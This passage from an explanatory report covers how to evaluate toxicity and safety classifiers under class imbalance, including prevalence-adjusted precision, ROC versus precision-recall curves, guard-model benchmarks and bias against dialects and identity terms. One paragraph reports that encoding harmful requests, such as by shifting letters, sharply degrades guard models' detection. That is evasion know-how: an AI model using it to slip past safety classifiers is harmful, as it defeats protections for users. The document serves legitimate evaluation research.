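| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | classifier with plain cross-entropy | 82.9 |
| | the same, with label smoothing | 82.9 |
| | the same, with generalised cross-entropy | 81.8 |
| | the same, with longer training | 83.4 |

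Label smoothing makes the training targets slightly less extreme than 0 and 1, and generalised cross-entropy limits the influence of texts that the model gets badly wrong. Neither beat plain cross-entropy, but training for longer helped a little. Both losses are meant for unreliable labels, not imbalance, so focal loss or class weights could still help. The two language models had different initial training, so the gap between them isn't due only to how they give the verdict.

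A classifier may have another advantage when false alarms have to be rare. At thresholds that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, ModernBERT caught 44.8% of the harmful ones, while a model that reasons before its verdict caught 10.1%. The reasoning model's scores were mostly close to 0 or 1, which left little room to adjust the threshold. A model that writes only the verdict might not have this problem.

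Developers can also skip training and give a large language model the labelling guidelines and a few examples. Class counts then matter much less, because the model doesn't learn from the full dataset. On the app reviews, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached an average F1 of 0.642 this way, compared with 0.591 for the best trained classifier, and its F1 for anger was 0.63. But it took 1.2 seconds per sentence, about 1,100 times as long as the classifier. A platform that screens millions of comments a day may therefore prefer to use a large model to write or label rare training examples, and a small one for screening.

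## Testing on rare and graded harms

A model that labels every text in CMD "low harm" would be right about 14,151 of 19,998 texts, an accuracy of 71%, but it would miss all 1,915 high-harm texts. Testers need a separate score for each class to detect this failure.

### Precision, recall and F1

Recall is the share of the texts with a label that a model finds, and *precision* is the share of the texts given the label that really have it. F1 combines the two:

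F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 stays close to the lower of the two. A model with 100% precision and 10% recall has an F1 of only 0.18. These are the scores of the model that always answers "low":

| Harm | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 71% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Medium | none (0 / 0) | 0% | 0 |
| High | none (0 / 0) | 0% | 0 |

*Macro F1* is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, which is (0.83 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.28 here. *Micro F1* pools the decisions for all labels before calculating precision and recall. Each of the model's 5,847 wrong answers is both a false alarm for "low" and a miss for another level, so micro precision, recall and F1 are all 71%. Micro F1 always equals accuracy when each text gets exactly one answer.

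With several yes/no labels, accuracy is even less informative. A model that never applied any of Jigsaw's six labels would be right in 96.3% of its 957,426 decisions. Its micro F1 would be 0, because F1 does not count correct "no" answers. But micro F1 depends mostly on the common labels. Macro F1 gives a label on 30 test texts the same weight as one on 30,000, which makes it a better measure for rare harms but a noisier one. Because macro F1 is an average, a good score can hide the model's failure to detect one of the labels.

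### Precision depends on prevalence

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. The table shows its results on collections of 100,000 texts.

| Prevalence | Harmful texts caught | Harmless texts flagged | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45,000 | 1,000 | 98% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 9,000 | 1,800 | 83% | 0.87 |
| 1% | 900 | 1,980 | 31% | 0.46 |
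| 0.1% | 90 | 1,998 | 4% | 0.08 |

The classifier distinguishes harmful from harmless text equally well in every row. At a prevalence of 0.1%, though, moderators would have to read 23 flagged texts to find one that is harmful.

A balanced benchmark makes this problem hard to see. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 1% would raise precision only from 98% to 99% when half the texts are harmful, but would almost double it, from 4% to 8%, at a prevalence of 0.1%.

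Anyone who knows a classifier's recall (r) and false alarm rate (f) can restate its precision for a different prevalence (π):

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on a benchmark in which 57% of the prompts were unsafe. PolyGuard-8B, the best at judging prompts, missed 9.58% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 9.11% of the safe ones, for an F1 of 0.91. With the same error rates, its precision would be 9% if one prompt in 100 were unsafe, and 1% if one in 1,000 were.

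If a paper gives only precision (P) and recall, its readers can work out the false alarm rate from the share of harmful texts in the test set:

f = r × π / (1 − π) × (1 − P) / P

For example, 90% precision and 80% recall on a balanced test set imply a false alarm rate of 0.8 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 8.9%. At a prevalence of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of 8%. F1 alone is not enough for this calculation, because many pairs of error rates can produce the same score.

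Restated figures are estimates because they assume that the benchmark's error rates also hold in real use. Harmless messages on a gardening forum may be easier to recognise than the borderline cases in a benchmark, and real harmful messages may be subtler than those in the benchmark.

High prevalence also raises the F1 of a useless model. On a test set with 57% unsafe prompts, a guard that flagged everything would have an F1 of 0.73. Llama Guard 4 scored 0.67 on TRACE's prompts, although it is surely more useful than a guard that flags everything.

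### The dispute over ROC and precision-recall curves

Precision and recall change with the threshold, so researchers often plot a model's performance at every threshold. A *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic) plots recall against the false alarm rate. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random scores give 0.5. A *precision-recall curve* plots precision against recall. Researchers often estimate the area under this curve with average precision. Random scores give an area equal to the prevalence.

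Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, give the standard case for using the precision-recall curve when positives are rare. They simulated a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. The ROC curve was the same for both sets. At one point on that curve, the classifier found 500 positives in each set, with 160 false positives in the balanced set and 1,600 in the imbalanced one. Precision at that point fell from about 75% to 25%, and only the precision-recall curve showed the drop.

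They also compared programs that search for genes, using 111 real genes and 13,444 other candidates, and the program with the best ROC area did not have the best precision-recall area. It had a ROC area of 0.89 but a precision-recall area of only 0.05, while another program had a ROC area of 0.77 and a precision-recall area of 0.11.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the general rule that the precision-recall area is better for rare classes. They proved that the two areas differ in which mistakes they count most:

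- ROC area = 1 − average of f
- precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (f / share of all texts flagged)

Each average is taken over the positives, using each one's score in turn as the threshold. Only a tiny share of texts is flagged when the threshold is near the top of the ranking, so dividing by that share makes a mistake there count far more.

Here is an invented example with 100 texts, two of them harmful, ranked from highest to lowest score:

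| Places of the two harmful texts | ROC area | Average precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd and 10th | 0.954 | 0.35 |
| 1st and 10th | 0.959 | 0.60 |
| 2nd and 9th | 0.959 | 0.36 |

Moving either harmful text up one place in the ranking raises the ROC area by the same amount, but average precision rises by 0.25 for the first text and by 0.01 for the second.

McDermott and colleagues therefore base the choice on how people will use the model. They recommend the precision-recall area when false alarms are expensive and only the highest-scoring cases matter, as in choosing molecules for costly lab tests. They prefer the ROC area when the model's use is unknown or misses do serious harm, as in cancer screening. They also warn that the precision-recall area can favour improvements for groups in which positive cases are more common. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 that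 made the general claim, 167 of them without a citation.

The two positions are more compatible than they look. Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that a ROC curve can make a model look useful when most of its flags would be false. McDermott and colleagues are right that rarity alone doesn't determine which mistakes matter, but their case for using the ROC area when misses are costly is weaker, because that area gives no extra weight to the low-scoring harmful texts a classifier is likely to miss. For a safety classifier with a known use, it is more useful to report recall at an acceptable false alarm rate, along with precision at the expected prevalence.

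### HateDay

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HateDay*, measured how well hate speech detectors work on a representative day of Twitter. They randomly sampled 240,000 tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022, excluding retweets. The sample had 20,000 tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and a majority vote set the final label.

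On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, with a low of 0.2% in Kenya and a high of 1.7% in India. Offensive tweets were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the sample.

The researchers tested Perspective API, open-source classifiers and two small general-purpose language models. Average precision was 9.4% on HateDay, compared with 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short test cases written to probe particular weaknesses. The table shows the best model for some of the HateDay samples, along with its score on academic data.

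| Sample | Model | Academic datasets | HateDay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | Perspective API | 58.9% | 10.1% |
| French | Perspective API | 40.1% | 37.7% |
| German | open-source classifier | 64.3% | 19.3% |
| Indonesian | Perspective API | 65.5% | 11.1% |
| India | Perspective API | 61.9% | 42.9% |

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that academic tests greatly overestimate real performance. The tests do overestimate precision, but the comparison doesn't show that the models are worse at recognising hate on Twitter, because average precision depends partly on how common hate speech is in the dataset. Random scores would have an average precision of about 0.7% on HateDay, but about 67% on the English version of HateCheck, where about two-thirds of the cases are hateful.

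The results on human review show how low prevalence adds to moderators' workload. To catch more than 80% of the hateful tweets, moderators would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million a day in English. At a prevalence of 0.7%, catching 80% by reviewing 10% means flagging about 9.5% of the non-hateful tweets. The same error rates would give an F1 of 0.84 on a balanced test set, which most papers would present as a good result.

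Other findings do suggest a mismatch between the academic datasets and Twitter. On average, 32% of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful. Political hate was more common on Twitter than in academic datasets for two-thirds of the samples, and the best models missed it disproportionately often. Models also did better where the targets of hate in academic datasets resembled those on Twitter (a correlation of 0.76), while the amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. With only 12 samples, this is only suggestive.

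The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the two language models had only 8 billion parameters, so current models may well do better. But hate would still be just as rare. If 0.7% of tweets are hateful and moderators review 1% of all tweets, 30% of what they review will be harmless even with a perfect ranking. With that much review, the models in the study caught 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples.

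### Rare trigger warnings

An earlier study, *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem* (Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues, 2023), shows how much scores can vary between labels in one schema. The researchers trained models to put warnings on fan fiction, stories that fans write about existing characters. They converted the writers' own tags on 1.1 million stories from the website Archive of Our Own into 36 warnings, such as violence, self-harm and racism.

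The best model, which combined many decision trees, had a micro F1 of 0.52 and a macro F1 of 0.30. Its scores for some of the warnings were:

| Warning | F1 |
| --- | --- |
| Pornography (the most common) | 0.88 |
| Childbirth | 0.63 |
| Violence (the second most common) | 0.33 |
| Transphobia | 0.34 |
| Racism | 0.17 |
| Body-shaming (the rarest) | 0.00 |

None of the four models tested scored above 0.00 on body-shaming. Violence had far more examples than childbirth but scored much lower, so rarity alone doesn't explain the low scores. Childbirth probably has a more distinctive vocabulary, and authors may disagree about how much violence deserves a warning.

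Merging the 36 warnings into seven broad ones raised macro F1 to 0.56, but readers would get less specific warnings and might skip stories they could have read comfortably.

The best model's micro precision was 0.72 and its recall 0.40. Wiegmann and colleagues point out that recall should be the higher of the two, since a missed warning does more harm than an unnecessary one. The study left out stories without any warnings, so precision would probably be lower across the whole archive. But story authors sometimes forget a warning, and a model that correctly supplied it would be scored as making a false positive.

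### Errors on ordered levels

Accuracy and F1 treat every wrong answer alike, but rating a high-harm text as low is worse than rating it as medium. In an invented test with 700 low-harm, 200 medium-harm and 100 high-harm texts, models A and B give the same ratings to all the low-harm and medium-harm texts:

- Of the low-harm texts, they rate 650 low and 50 medium.
- Of the medium-harm texts, they rate 150 medium, 40 low and 10 high.

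They differ only on the high-harm texts. Both rate 60 correctly, but A rates the other 40 medium and B rates them low.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Always "low" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 86% | 86% | 70% |
| Macro F1 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.27 |
| Within-one accuracy | 100% | 96% | 90% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Class-averaged error | 0.24 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0 |
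| High-harm texts rated low | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Macro F1 prefers the more dangerous model, because A's 40 mistakes lower its precision on the medium level. The ordinal measures all prefer A.

*Within-one accuracy* counts an answer as correct if it is at most one level off. It is almost useless on a three-level scale, where a model that always answers "medium" scores 100%. *Mean absolute error* is the average number of levels by which a model is wrong. Most texts are low harm, so a model can have a small error even if it does badly on the rare level.

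The *class-averaged error* fixes this by calculating the mean error for each true level, then averaging the results. A's errors are 0.07 for low, 0.25 for medium and 0.40 for high, which average 0.24. B's error on the high level is 0.80. Weighted kappa, here with quadratic weights, compares the model's ratings with the gold labels as if they came from two annotators.

These measures all make assumptions about the distances between levels, and they treat rating a low-harm text high as just as bad as rating a high-harm text low. The measure in the last row of the table avoids both problems, so a safety test should include it alongside any average.

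The largest guard model that Wang and colleagues trained on five safety levels had a mean absolute error of 0.33. The test set was balanced for requests and responses, so a class-averaged error would probably be similar, but the mean absolute error could be quite different on real traffic.

The gold labels in that test came from other models. When five people rated 600 examples, the guard model matched their most common answer only 60% of the time, with a mean absolute error of 0.51 and a weighted kappa of 0.81. The labels behind its training data matched less often, at 53%, with a kappa of 0.73. The guard model may have learned to smooth out some of the individual models' mistakes, whereas a perfect match with the original labels would have reproduced them.

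### A threshold for each label

If a model's probabilities are accurate, this formula gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The 10% threshold mentioned earlier applies when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. When a swear word slips through a filter, the miss might be only as bad as a false alarm, which makes the threshold 50%. A single threshold for all labels would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

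A model's probabilities have to fit the prevalence of the harm where the model will run. Suppose a model trained on a balanced dataset gives a message a 90% chance of being a threat, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1% of messages on the platform are threats, the odds become 9 × 0.01 / 0.99 = 0.09, which is a probability of 8%. Class weights and focal loss also distort probabilities, so developers often choose thresholds by trying several on a labelled development set.

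In this invented example, a development set has 100 threats among 100,000 messages. The last three columns show the total penalty when a false alarm counts as 1 and a miss counts as 10, 100 or 1,000.

| Threshold | Threats caught | False alarms | F1 | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 100 | Miss costs 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | **550** | 5,050 | 50,050 |
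| Middle | 80 | 400 | 0.28 | 600 | **2,400** | 20,400 |
| Low | 95 | 3,000 | 0.06 | 3,050 | 3,500 | **8,000** |

A developer who chose the threshold with the best F1 would always pick the high one, even if each miss were 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. F1 is a reasonable way to compare models when nobody knows how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, but a poor way to set a threshold for a serious harm.

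Some teams have a fixed number of reviewers instead of a known cost. They can set the threshold to flag as many messages as the reviewers can read, then check how many harmful messages go unread.

Tuning thresholds can also make comparisons between models unfair. For most benchmarks, Wang and colleagues used separate validation data to choose a threshold for their own models' risk scores. Guards that answer only "safe" or "unsafe" had no threshold to tune. Part of the 4-point lead that Wang and colleagues report on multimodal benchmarks may therefore come from tuning.

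### Error bars for small classes

HateDay's Kenyan sample has only 31 hateful tweets, so if a model found about half of them, the 95% margin of error on its recall would be roughly 18 percentage points. Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge that having so few hateful tweets makes their results uncertain.

A threshold chosen on a small class is just as uncertain. If a developer lowers the threshold until the model catches 18 of 20 threats, true recall could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Testing on the same 20 threats would also overstate recall, because the developer chose the threshold to suit them.

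The number of harmless texts also matters. Suppose a classifier with 90% recall wrongly flags 20 of 1,000 harmless texts. The 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate runs from about 1.2% to 3.1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would then be between 3% and 7%, even if the recall figure is exact.

Even with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless texts, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3%, and precision at a prevalence of 0.1% could be as low as 23%. As with Pinterest's labeller, the remedy is to check tens of thousands of harmless texts, which are easy to find.

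Testers can use a *bootstrap* to estimate confidence intervals for F1 and other scores that have no simple interval formula. They draw a new test set of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives an approximate confidence interval. This interval can be too narrow when there are very few positives. If a model finds all five threats in the original test set, every resampled set that contains a threat will also show 100% recall.

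### Guard models by category and type of input

Recent tests show large differences that a guard's overall score hides. Wu and colleagues built TRACE from 1,993 English and Chinese prompts covering nine risk categories. The benchmark also includes chatbots' answers and *reasoning traces*, the working that some models write before answering. Three language models labelled each part by majority vote, and people took over when none of the models in the majority could quote supporting evidence from the text.

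The 18 guards averaged an F1 of 0.76 on prompts, 0.71 on answers and 0.66 on reasoning traces. A trace can contain dangerous instructions even if the final answer is a refusal, so a developer who shows traces to users needs to test the guard on them separately.

Two guards with similar scores can also make opposite mistakes. Llama Guard 4 and WildGuard missed more unsafe texts, while the ShieldGemma models and Llama Guard 2 flagged far too many safe ones, which would overwhelm reviewers when unsafe texts are rare.

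Only a few of the guards name the type of risk. On this task, the scores look very different:

| Guard | F1 for detecting unsafe prompts | F1 for naming the category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPTSafeGuard-20B | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| NemotronGuard-8B | 0.86 | 0.27 |
| PolyGuard-8B | 0.91 | 0.17 |

The guard that was best at detecting harmful prompts was the worst at naming their category. This may be partly because the guards' own category lists differ from TRACE's. Naming the category correctly matters if a platform handles categories differently, for example by sending self-harm to a trained counsellor and fraud to an investigator. But these scores don't show how many self-harm prompts each guard missed, which a platform would need to know to set a separate threshold for self-harm.

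TRACE also includes ten ways of disguising a harmful request. The most effective was encoding it, for example by shifting every letter along the alphabet. On reasoning traces from these prompts, YuFeng-XGuard-8B's F1 fell from 0.84 to 0.39 and PolyGuard-8B's from 0.83 to 0.15. An attacker needs only one method that works, so the worst result matters more for security than the average.

Machine-written tests can be too easy. Machlovi and colleagues tested existing guards on GPT-HateCheck, a synthetic set of hate speech cases, and the guards averaged an F1 of 0.92. Their own model, SafePhi, reached a similar level after training on 10% of the cases. The researchers suspect that models score well on this set because the synthetic text has regularities they can learn from a small sample.

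Human-labelled tests also have problems, including questionable labels. One tweet in the merged dataset reads "Truth is ate yellow snow as a child" and is labelled "unsafe". SafePhi, Llama Guard and OpenAI's moderation service all classified it as safe, which counted as a miss for each, while ShieldGemma flagged it and was scored as correct.

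## Uneven errors across groups of people

A classifier can have few false alarms overall and still flag most of the harmless comments that mention a particular group of people. This can happen when a word that names the group appears mostly in toxic training examples, because the classifier learns to treat the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

### Words that name a group

In this invented training set, a tenth of all comments are toxic, but the share is 80% among those that contain the word "gay":

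| Comments | Toxic | Harmless | Share toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With "gay" | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Without "gay" | 960 | 8,990 | 9.6% |
| All | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10% |

Suppose a classifier flags every comment that contains "gay" and gets everything else right. Its accuracy is 99.9%, and its false alarm rate is 0.1%. But it flags all ten harmless comments that contain "gay", so people on that website can't use the word without being flagged.

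*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reports this kind of skew in 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. Classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The last column of the table is a rough estimate that assumes 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, the same share as in the test set.

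| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Comments with the term that are toxic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

### Adding harmless texts

Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the affected terms until each term's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. In the invented example, this would take 350 more harmless comments with "gay", so that 40 of the 400 would be toxic, or 10%. They balanced short and long comments separately, since toxic comments tend to be short. The 4,620 added texts came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed were harmless. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were harmless.

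They then tested the classifier on 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, made by inserting about 50 identity terms into templates. For each term, they measured the gap between its false alarm rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. They did the same for the rate of missed toxic sentences.

| Training data | Sum of false alarm gaps | Sum of miss gaps | ROC area on ordinary comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
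| Original comments | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| With 4,620 random article texts | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| With 4,620 texts containing the terms | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

These sums probably cover all ten training runs of each model, because about 50 gaps of at most 1 each can't add up to 74. If so, the average false alarm gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10 or 11. Adding random article texts didn't help, so the improvement came from the terms, not just from having more data.

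These sums measure how much the error rates differ between terms, not how high they are. A classifier that missed more abuse would not score worse if the increase were the same for every group. The template sentences are also much simpler than real comments.

### Three measures of ranking errors

Error rates also depend on the threshold. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) avoided this dependence by using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the share of toxic–harmless pairs in which a model scores the toxic comment higher. They calculated it for three pairings, where the "subgroup" is the comments that mention a group and the "background" is the rest.

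| Measure | Toxic comments | Harmless comments | A low value means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subgroup AUC | mention the group | mention the group | the model can't separate toxic from harmless comments about the group |
| Background-positive subgroup-negative (BPSN) AUC | don't mention it | mention it | false alarms on comments about the group |
| Background-negative subgroup-positive (BNSP) AUC | mention it | don't mention it | missed abuse in comments about the group |

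Here are a model's scores for eight invented comments:

| | Harmless | Toxic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mention the group | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.85, 0.9 |
| Don't mention it | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.8 |

The subgroup and BNSP AUCs are both 1. The BPSN AUC is 0.75 because one of its four pairs is in the wrong order, with the harmless comment at 0.7 scoring higher than the toxic one at 0.6. No single threshold classifies all eight comments correctly, although the model separates toxic from harmless perfectly within each row.

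Borkan and colleagues found a similar pattern in Perspective API. On template sentences containing "gay", the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.57. The sixth version, which Jigsaw trained with added harmless texts, had a BPSN AUC of 0.84.

The results on real comments were less encouraging. Crowdworkers labelled 450,000 of the Civil Comments with the groups they mentioned. Of the comments that mentioned gay people, 28% were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The sixth version did better than the first on short comments, where most of the texts had been added, but the difference was much smaller when the test included longer comments. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among short comments, and Jigsaw had added no harmless texts for those groups. Adding harmless texts therefore seems to help mainly with the terms and text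 lengths that developers think to include.

### Tweets in African American English

Classifiers can also make more mistakes about text written by members of a group, even if it doesn't mention the group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied this in two datasets of tweets, one collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Founta and colleagues. Sap's team used software that estimates from a tweet's words how likely it is to be in African American English, then trained a classifier on each dataset.

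| | Davidson ("offensive") | Founta ("abusive") |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation between the dialect and the label | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False positive rate, African American English | 46.3% | 26.0% |
| False positive rate, white-aligned English | 9.0% | 4.5% |

On Davidson and colleagues' data, the classifier wrongly flagged 46.3% of non-toxic tweets in African American English, yet its overall accuracy was higher for that dialect (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%). *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) helps explain why. In that dataset, 98% of tweets in African American English have a toxic label, compared with 80% of the others, so flagging every tweet in the dialect would be 98% accurate. Only about 100 tweets in the dialect are labelled non-toxic, so the 46.3% figure is imprecise. The keyword search used to collect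 the dataset may have caused some of the skew, since some slurs have friendly uses in the dialect.

Sap and colleagues also ran both classifiers on a separate collection of tweets. Tweets in African American English were more than twice as likely as those in white-aligned English to be classified as offensive or abusive. This shows bias only if tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average, which the researchers assumed but did not test.

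Their experiment with annotators gives more direct evidence. Crowdworkers rated 1,351 tweets under three conditions, with five ratings per tweet in each. One group saw no information about dialect, one saw the tweet's estimated dialect, and one was told to consider the author's likely race. The table shows the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

| Information given | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
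| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. But a lower rate isn't necessarily more accurate, because some annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Also, 75% of the annotators were white, so the experiment doesn't show how speakers of the dialect would have rated the tweets.

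Hiring more Black annotators may not be enough to solve the problem. In their later study of annotators' attitudes, Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white annotators in how offensive they rated such tweets. The measurement is also disputed. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) warns that identifying a dialect from written text is difficult and contested, and that most research on racial bias in this field covers only African American English.

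*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) avoids the assumption that tweets in both dialects are equally toxic by comparing messages with the same meaning. Törnberg wrote 20 messages in both African American and standard American English and asked 19 language models whether each was toxic. Eighteen of the models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. The sample is small and the constructed messages may not sound like natural speech, but the result suggests that replacing crowdworkers with language models won't remove this bias from a dataset.

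### Over-sensitive language models

Offensive words account for only some of language models' false alarms. In *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 30,000 Civil Comments that people had judged harmless. These are GPT-4o's results when it had to answer yes or no:

| Harmless comments | Number | Flagged as toxic | False alarm rate |
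| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With offensive terms | 1,381 | 674 | 49% |
| Without offensive terms | 28,619 | 1,589 | 6% |

Offensive terms made a false alarm about nine times as likely, but 70% of the false alarms were on comments without any. The question format also had a large effect. When GPT-4o instead rated toxicity from 1 to 5 and only a 4 or 5 counted as toxic, the false alarm rate fell to 17% for comments with offensive terms and 1% for those without.

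To look for other causes, the researchers asked three models to imagine who might have written a short comment and in what situation. They then compared the scenes imagined for harmless comments that a model had flagged with the scenes for comments it had correctly passed. Politics was much more prominent in the scenes for flagged comments, while race made little difference.

They also put an introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged 0.98% of the comments when the introduction was "In a discussion about something, someone commented", 1.36% when it mentioned politics and a Democrat, and 2.14% when it mentioned politics and a Republican. GPT-4 Turbo flagged 0.60%, 0.60% and 0.76%, respectively. These effects are small, the models are now old, and the researchers didn't test introductions that named racial groups.

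### Reclaimed slurs

Some groups have reclaimed slurs that outsiders use against them, so the same word can express affection or contempt. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites HateCheck results in which four older classifiers were right about only 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs, but almost all harmless swearing.

Newer systems also perform poorly. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API on 300 posts. Each post contained one of three slurs that target Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post, and about 59% of the uses were reclaimed.

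Agreement with the community's majority label was poor, with kappa between −0.10 and 0.30. It was worst for the slur against Black people, for which almost every system had a negative kappa. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use and nearly every derogatory one. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been 59% accurate. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model beat that, both after Chance and Chang added definitions to the prompt.

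The comparison is somewhat unfair to the systems. The annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not include this assumption. WildGuard is also designed for requests to chatbots, not social media posts. However, a platform that uses one of these systems often won't know who wrote a post either, so similar mistakes are likely in practice.

ShieldGemma's policy is written in the prompt, so Chance and Chang could add a sentence saying that reclaimed language is not a violation. This raised the model's F1 for finding reclaimed uses from 0.45 to 0.64. Its average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. They conclude that the change made the model more lenient without making it better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the model may also have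 become slightly better at this, but it would probably now miss some real abuse.

### Fewer false alarms or fewer misses

Most remedies involve a similar trade-off. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, argue that making a classifier less sensitive to a dialect also leaves its speakers less protected from abuse.

A separate threshold for each group shows the trade-off most clearly. Suppose a classifier scores 1,000 harmless and 100 toxic tweets in one dialect:

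| Threshold | Harmless tweets flagged | Toxic tweets missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 460 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 90 | 30 |

The higher threshold prevents 370 false alarms but misses 25 more toxic tweets. Raising the threshold adds fewer misses if the model separates toxic and harmless texts well within the group. In the earlier example with eight comments, a threshold of 0.75 for comments about the group and 0.45 for the rest would produce no mistakes. A high subgroup AUC with a low BPSN AUC is therefore a sign that a separate threshold could work.

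There seems to be little published evidence on separate thresholds for toxic text, and Borkan and colleagues left the choice of thresholds to future work. Using a separate threshold for a dialect would also require guessing each author's dialect. In Sap and colleagues' data, estimated dialect correlated at only 0.21 with whether authors said they were African American.

Reweighting needs no new texts, but it relies heavily on the few that exist. To bring the toxic share for "gay" down to 10% in the invented training set, a developer could count each of the ten harmless comments 36 times, but any labelling mistakes among them would also count 36 times. The developer could instead give each of the 40 toxic comments 1/36 of its normal weight, but the classifier would then learn very little from them and might miss similar abuse.

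Another approach is adversarial training, which penalises a classifier if a second model can work out a text's dialect from the classifier's internal representation of it. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020) report in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that this substantially reduced false positives for African American English with little effect on overall performance. But if the test labels are biased against the dialect, a fairer classifier will score lower where it disagrees with them, so it is hard to judge how the method affects the amount of real hate speech the classifier misses. Filtering suspect examples out of the training data has worked less well, because models trained on the remaining data still flagged some dialects disproportionately.

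Of these remedies, adding harmless texts has the best evidence and probably the lowest risk, because it leaves the toxic examples in place. In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, the gaps in both miss rates and false alarm rates shrank. This remedy works best when the new texts resemble those the classifier will label. CMD's harmless rewrites could serve as new texts if they keep the name of the group, but they are carefully worded, so a developer should add ordinary comments as well.

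Testers need to measure both false alarms and missed abuse for each group. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages and found that the language in which a system performed worst could appear to be the most fairly treated if only false alarms were counted. A system that recognises almost nothing in a language rarely flags harmless texts, but it also misses abusive ones.
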